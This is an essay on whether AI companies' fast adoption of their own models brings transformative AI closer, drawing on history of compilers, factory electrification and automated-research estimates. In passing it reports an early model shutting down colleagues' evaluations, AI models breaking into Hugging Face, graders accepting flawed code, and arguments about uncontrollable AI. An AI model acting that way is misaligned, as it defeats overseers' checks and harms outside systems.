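Software companies can use a product themselves as soon as it runs, and the staff who find a fault can often fix it. To use their own robots, robot makers need a factory and enough repetitive work for the robots to do.

| Product | Producer's own use | What made it early | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp compiler, MIT, 1962 | Translated its own code | Its authors were also its users | Ran many times faster |
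| Windows NT, Microsoft, early 1990s | Developers worked on unfinished versions | They could tolerate faults and repair them | Found faults before customers did |
| Fanuc's industrial robots, from 2001 | Built other robots, unsupervised for up to 30 days | Expertise and a large volume of similar work | Needed fewer workers |

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a new compiler makes programs ten times as fast. If it translates its own code, it becomes ten times as fast too. Translating itself a second time doesn't make it any faster, because the same compiler produces the same result from the same code. The next improvement has to come from a programmer with a new idea, though the faster compiler shortens the wait to test it.

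Chip design is a stronger example of a technology that helps improve itself. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers could draw its layout by hand. A large modern chip has tens of billions, which nobody could arrange without software running on earlier chips. In 2021 Google researchers reported that AI had laid out parts of the company's own AI chips in under six hours, a job that normally took engineers months. Other researchers disputed how well its layouts compared with those from existing methods.

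Even so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, without speeding up. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better design tools made the later chips possible, but the problems also became harder. Chip designers had little head start, since they mostly worked on computers that other businesses could buy.

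### General Electric and the electric motor

Before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under a factory's ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was running. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that by early 1892 General Electric had installed 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops at its works in Schenectady, New York. Each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines, an arrangement engineers called group drive. This was probably the first large-scale use of group drive.

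General Electric made motors, employed people who understood them, and had nearly twelve acres of workshops to power. Its own factory was also a good advertisement for the motors. In 1893 a General Electric salesman proposed group drive for a textile mill in South Carolina, while competitors offered motors that would turn the old shafts. The mill chose General Electric's bid, although it was the most expensive.

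The early gains were small. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. Even the largest of these savings therefore reduced total costs by less than 1%:

25% × 3% = 0.75%

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Factory owners could then arrange machines in the order they were used, move materials with overhead cranes and change a machine's speed easily. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

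Most factories took decades to switch to electric motors. Motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Machine tool makers had to redesign their products around motors, and the new tools probably did not come into wide use until after the First World War. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer found it hard to say which kind of drive was better without knowing all the conditions in a factory.

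The economic historian Paul David made this delay in electrifying factories famous in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared it with the slow economic effects of computers. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) explain that factories built for steam still worked, so replacing them did not pay, and that electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. For roughly three decades, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year.

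Electricity was only one cause of the faster productivity growth. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. Productivity growth increased in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the gains extended beyond makers of electrical equipment. These figures don't measure how far ahead General Electric had been, but adopting motors early was clearly no substitute for redesigning factories later.

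### Producers that came late

Some producers adopt their own technology later than their customers do. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant, where it handled hot metal parts. A small company that has built only a few robots has little repetitive work for them to do, whereas a car maker has plenty.

AT&T was much slower. A smaller company opened the first automatic telephone exchange in 1892, in Indiana. AT&T, which owned a manufacturer of telephone equipment, did not start replacing its operators on a large scale until 1919, and it converted its last manual exchange in 1978. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the company, so AT&T had to change much more than the switches.

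Amazon began renting out servers in 2006 but did not finish moving its own retail site's web servers to the service until November 2010. It also sold database software for years while its retail business depended on databases from a rival, Oracle. The retail business turned off its last Oracle database in October 2019, after moving about 7,500 databases. Amazon had the expertise, owned the replacement and needed nobody's permission. Like the factory owners who kept their steam engines, it was slow because it had a large system that already worked.

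### Why famous cases can mislead

Historians are more likely to write about a robot maker that builds its robots with robots than about one that uses ordinary assembly workers. Suppose 20 out of 100 producers were early users of their own technology, and historians wrote about 15 of them and 10 of the other 80. Early users would make up 60% of the published cases but only 20% of all producers.

The research described above does not solve this problem. Besides Brown and Sharpe, Thomson draws on studies of ten other firms, all innovators. Von Hippel reports surveys in which 10% to nearly 40% of users developed or modified products, but notes that about half of the surveys were not designed to find representative rates. Companies whose in-house experiments failed may have left few records.

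A fairer test would be to pick the technologies first, such as every new machine in a trade catalogue from a given year, and then find out who used each one earliest. It would have to leave out products that cannot be used in their own production, such as heart valves. Without such a count, the historical cases can show how a producer gains a head start, but not how often this happens.

### How an AI model compares

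An AI model is most like a compiler, because the people who build it can use it the same day and run many copies. It also has a shorter life than a steam engine or a factory, and a company that replaces its model several times a year has little old equipment to protect. The main cause of delay in David's account therefore hardly applies to the model itself.

The comparison with factory electrification can still apply to the way people work. A company that gives every researcher an agent but keeps the same code reviews and approvals is roughly like General Electric in 1892, which used new motors to turn old kinds of shaft. The OpenAI team that rebuilt its testing and review around agents moved closer to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. If the comparison holds, AI companies could have adopted AI very early and still have most of the gains ahead of them.

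Chips are scarce even inside AI companies, so these companies have a reason to save computing power. Coal mines had no such reason to save the slack coal they used as fuel.

AI differs most from these earlier cases in what the product can contribute to its successor. Wilkinson's engine blew air into a furnace and a compiler translates code, but people had to work out how to improve them. An AI model can propose an experiment and write the program to run it, although people still make most of the important research decisions. If models took over those decisions too, the loop would include the work of devising improvements, which people had to do in all of the earlier cases.

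That ability also makes faults harder to contain. When a motor failed in a factory with group drive, only the machines on its shaft stopped. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that shut down colleagues' evaluations affected all of Anthropic. Producers have often been early users because they could tolerate faults that customers would not, but this advantage shrinks if one fault can spread through all of a company's work.

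## Does low friction inside AI companies bring transformative AI closer?

AI companies put new models to work within days, while hospitals, law firms and banks often take years. AI companies can therefore quickly use each new model to build the next one, but this doesn't necessarily mean that transformative AI will come soon, although some people infer that it will. A company could automate its research and find that its models improve only slightly faster, or it could build far better models that the rest of the economy takes decades to use.

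The inference therefore depends on three further claims:

1. Outside AI companies, adoption limits the use of AI more than ability does. If AI mostly can't do the work yet, slow uptake in hospitals is a sign of weak models, and the same weakness may hold back research.
2. Automated research makes AI improve much faster.
3. The improvement reaches the wider world, which means that better models can do other kinds of work and that people let them.

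Low friction inside AI companies may bring transformative AI closer because only these companies have to adopt AI before progress speeds up. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, expects the workforces of the leading AI companies to grow from a few thousand people to hundreds of thousands of mostly artificial workers within a year or two. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. A state medical board that takes ten years to accept AI would not delay either development.

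### When friction changes the forecast

The earlier example used invented adoption lags of one month for AI companies and four years for law firms, a difference of 47 months. AI companies' head start is that difference minus any extra wait for AI to become able to do research:

| AI can do legal review | AI can do AI research | Law firms use it | AI companies use it | Head start for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
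| January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2032 | February 2028 | 47 months |
| January 2028 | January 2031 | January 2032 | February 2031 | 11 months |
| January 2028 | January 2033 | January 2032 | February 2033 | None (13 months behind) |

Friction matters most if AI becomes able to do research and legal work at the same time. If it can do research only five years after it can do legal work, law firms finish adopting it first despite their slowness, and the forecast for transformative AI depends almost entirely on when AI learns to do research.

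In 2025, Epoch AI expected something close to the last row because it thought research requires an unusually broad set of abilities. It judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, but for only one of the five most important. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic chemicals, while AI researchers work mostly on computers. AI companies have also handed more of their work to AI so far than most other employers have.

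A head start brings transformative AI closer only if automated research is faster. Suppose AI becomes able to do AI research in January 2028, and that at the old pace, developers would need eight more years to build AI capable of transforming the economy. Automated research goes four times as fast. A company that adopts it after one month finishes in about January 2030. If the company took four years to adopt it, as a law firm might, it would finish in January 2033. In general:

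time saved = difference in adoption lag × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)

Here the time saved is 47 × (1 − 1/4), or about 35 months. If automated research were only 1.2 times as fast, low friction would save about eight months. However fast the research becomes, low friction cannot save more than the 47 months of delay it avoids. It could bring transformative AI forward by decades only if AI companies would otherwise have taken decades to adopt their own models.

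### Unused ability outside AI research

AI companies try harder to automate some jobs than others. Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research. Other work matters to these companies mainly as a way to raise money. They have therefore already made most of the easy gains in automating research, and any remaining delay there is due to limits of the technology.

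Models may be able to do much more in other jobs than anyone has yet got them to do. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because AI companies' best staff are working on research. Once the companies have automated research, they can turn to everything else. Automation would then seem sudden to a teacher or a novelist, though researchers would have seen it happen steadily.

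If so, AI's present weakness in a profession may not be permanent. But companies have not ignored other fields as much as the argument implies. Microsoft, for example, has spent years on medical diagnosis. And even if a model suddenly became much more useful to doctors, the FDA, hospital purchasing and malpractice law could still delay its use.

### Does automated research speed up AI progress?

In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its progress by well under a factor of two. Newer evidence points to a larger effect. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Faster growth in computing power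 for training did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. The difference is large when we apply these figures to the invented example:

| Speedup | Time saved by low friction |
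|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4 months |
| 1.4 | 13 months |
| 2 | 24 months |
| 2.9 | 31 months |

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), invertedpassion points out that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and benefits from appearing to accelerate.

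The speedup could keep growing, since better models speed up the work on their successors. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

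Epoch AI doubts that research effort alone can sustain such growth, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, it calculates, the acceleration would fizzle out before AI software became ten times as efficient. A standard formula with an elasticity of 0.7 illustrates why:

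research output = (0.5 × C^−0.43 + 0.5 × E^−0.43)^−2.33

C is computing power and E is research effort, and both start at 1. If effort rises tenfold and computing power stays the same, output rises only about 2.4 times. Even unlimited effort can't raise output above about five times its original level. The equal weights of 0.5 are an assumption. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and if the elasticity is 1 or more, this ceiling disappears.

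AI companies would need more chips to get past such a ceiling. Epoch AI argues that AI could greatly speed up chip production only if companies throughout the supply chain used it widely. Friction at a chip factory or a power company would then slow AI research too, even though AI companies had adopted their own models right away.

Ball describes a wide range of possible outcomes. Amodei has said that AI companies make their training about four times as efficient each year. Ball considers a case in which ten times as many researchers produce ten times the usual gains, but thinks this is unlikely. They might only double the gains or increase them by a fifth, because human researchers had already found most of the possible improvements. In the worst case, they would find the same improvements sooner and then have none left to find.

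### Would better AI research produce better doctors and lawyers?

Even a very fast improvement in AI research might leave models weak at other work. Tom Reed makes the fullest case that progress needs wide use (Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*). The argument has four main steps:

1. Models become good at the things they have a chance to practise.
2. For most jobs, AI companies have descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the work. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.
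3. Better learning methods cannot fix this, because a model cannot learn from data that do not exist.
4. Simulations cannot fix it either, because nobody can simulate what customers or voters will want before those people have chosen.

On this view, AI companies can get the missing data only by putting their models to work across the economy, or by entering other industries themselves. Friction in hospitals and banks would then slow how fast AI improves as well as how fast it is used. Reed compares current training to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. A model that isn't used in real work could keep raising its test scores without getting better at that work. Something similar has happened in coding, where software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions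 that automatic graders accepted on a well-known test.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, disagrees. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he points out that breakthroughs in how models learn have repeatedly carried over to new fields. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for generating images.

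Patel also helped run a study of data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because people filtered it better or generated new data by computer. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in medicine or law, so automated researchers might do both too. But the study covers pretraining on public datasets, so it doesn't directly address Reed's objection, which is about practising a job.

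AI companies can also get practice data before a profession adopts AI, by paying its members. According to invertedpassion, specialist firms hire experts to design simulated tasks with documents, spreadsheets and rules for judging success. One example is the purchase of a foreign company with borrowed money. AI companies buy thousands of these tasks from an industry worth about $10 billion.

Reed sees such purchases as a sign that progress is piecemeal. He cites Mechanize, a company where one engineer may spend a week building a practice environment that corrects a single weakness in a model. But piecemeal work isn't necessarily slow. At that rate, 1,000 engineers could build about 50,000 environments in a year, and one AI company employee has already made about a thousand with AI's help. Making an environment resemble the real job is harder. An expert can write down how to value a company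 but may not know why one client trusts an adviser and another doesn't.

AI might also have a large effect without being good at everything. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling it (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). If Christiano is right, a model could be dangerous even if it still did a family doctor's job badly.

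According to Toner and colleagues, there may be a delay before automated research has large effects elsewhere. Its length would depend on how much data a model needs to learn a new task, and on whether the model can practise in simulation instead of waiting for each real experiment to finish before starting the next. A long delay could give governments time to respond.

### Could AI remove the friction itself?

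Some people expect friction to fade once AI is as good as top human experts at everything. They argue that skilled people can already overcome most friction, but there are too few of them. A hospital that struggles to connect a new system to its records could get a free AI consultant to do it. An AI worker could learn a job by watching colleagues and asking questions, like a new employee, so the hospital would not have to redesign its work first. AI salespeople could answer each manager's doubts, and AI lobbyists could fight restrictive laws. Competition would then put pressure on anyone who still refused to adopt AI. Uber grew in a similar way, expanding in many cities before officials approved it and using its popularity to resist bans.

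This argument is about future AI and accepts that friction matters for today's systems. It is strongest for integration and training, which mostly depend on skilled labour, and weaker where delays have other causes. More skill would not make a five-year drug trial show ten years of side effects, or let a consultant replace a lawyer as the person a court can punish. Utah quickly waived its licensing rules for AI prescriptions, yet the first service completed only about a quarter of requests. Lobbying can also provoke resistance. Less capable systems will probably come first, which would give people time to adapt to AI and to organise against it.

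Kapoor and colleagues reject both the idea that superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles and the idea that existing institutions are fixed. In their drug example, one side expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the other replies that clinical trials take years, which often ends the discussion. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. They forecast slower change because they think people and organisations will set its pace, so faster models alone would not bring the effects much closer.

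Anthropic, which stands to gain from faster adoption, also expects bottlenecks to determine how quickly most people feel AI's effects, even if AI learns to improve itself. Its examples are that more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. Anthropic has already seen such a bottleneck in computer security. Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and the main problem became fixing them fast enough.

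Whether transformative AI is close therefore depends partly on what the term means. A company might have AI that could transform the economy years before the economy changes. If the term means the change itself, any estimate of when it will arrive must include the time that hospitals, courts and factories take to adopt AI. Ball thinks most people might not notice a large acceleration at first, just as someone standing by a road might not notice the difference between cars passing at 200 and 300 miles an hour.

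Some of AI's effects do not depend on adoption by the organizations they affect. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without a purchase contract, and a criminal can use AI to attack a bank without the bank's approval. Friction in the professions delays many of AI's benefits but does little to delay this kind of harm.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

At the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected progress to slow and level off. The report sets out four ways in which automation could unfold:

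| Pattern | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and people drop out of the process |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but the extra research produces too little progress to sustain the acceleration |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI cannot do hold back the whole process |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do |

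These patterns can look alike for a long time. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, some people saw a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. As AI takes over more research tasks, some expect the rest to follow, while others suspect that AI has done the easy tasks first and will soon stall. The report concludes that new data may not settle the dispute in advance.

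In a more recent example, OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) sees this as a preview of AI research, where a company mostly needs to know whether a change improves its models and can often measure this. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks, such as the two research projects in which AI agents produced papers that reviewers rejected.

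Forecasts differ less than these arguments suggest. In November 2026 Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Epoch AI essay on broad automation, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50% (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both thought either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

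An earlier pilot study asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress, as much as from 2018 to 2024, in only two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting all kinds of events, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

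Toner and colleagues suggest collecting evidence on how well ability transfers, a question that divides the two sides more directly than how much code AI writes. Researchers could measure whether models need less data to learn an unfamiliar job as companies automate more of their research, and whether skills practised in simulation still work outside it.
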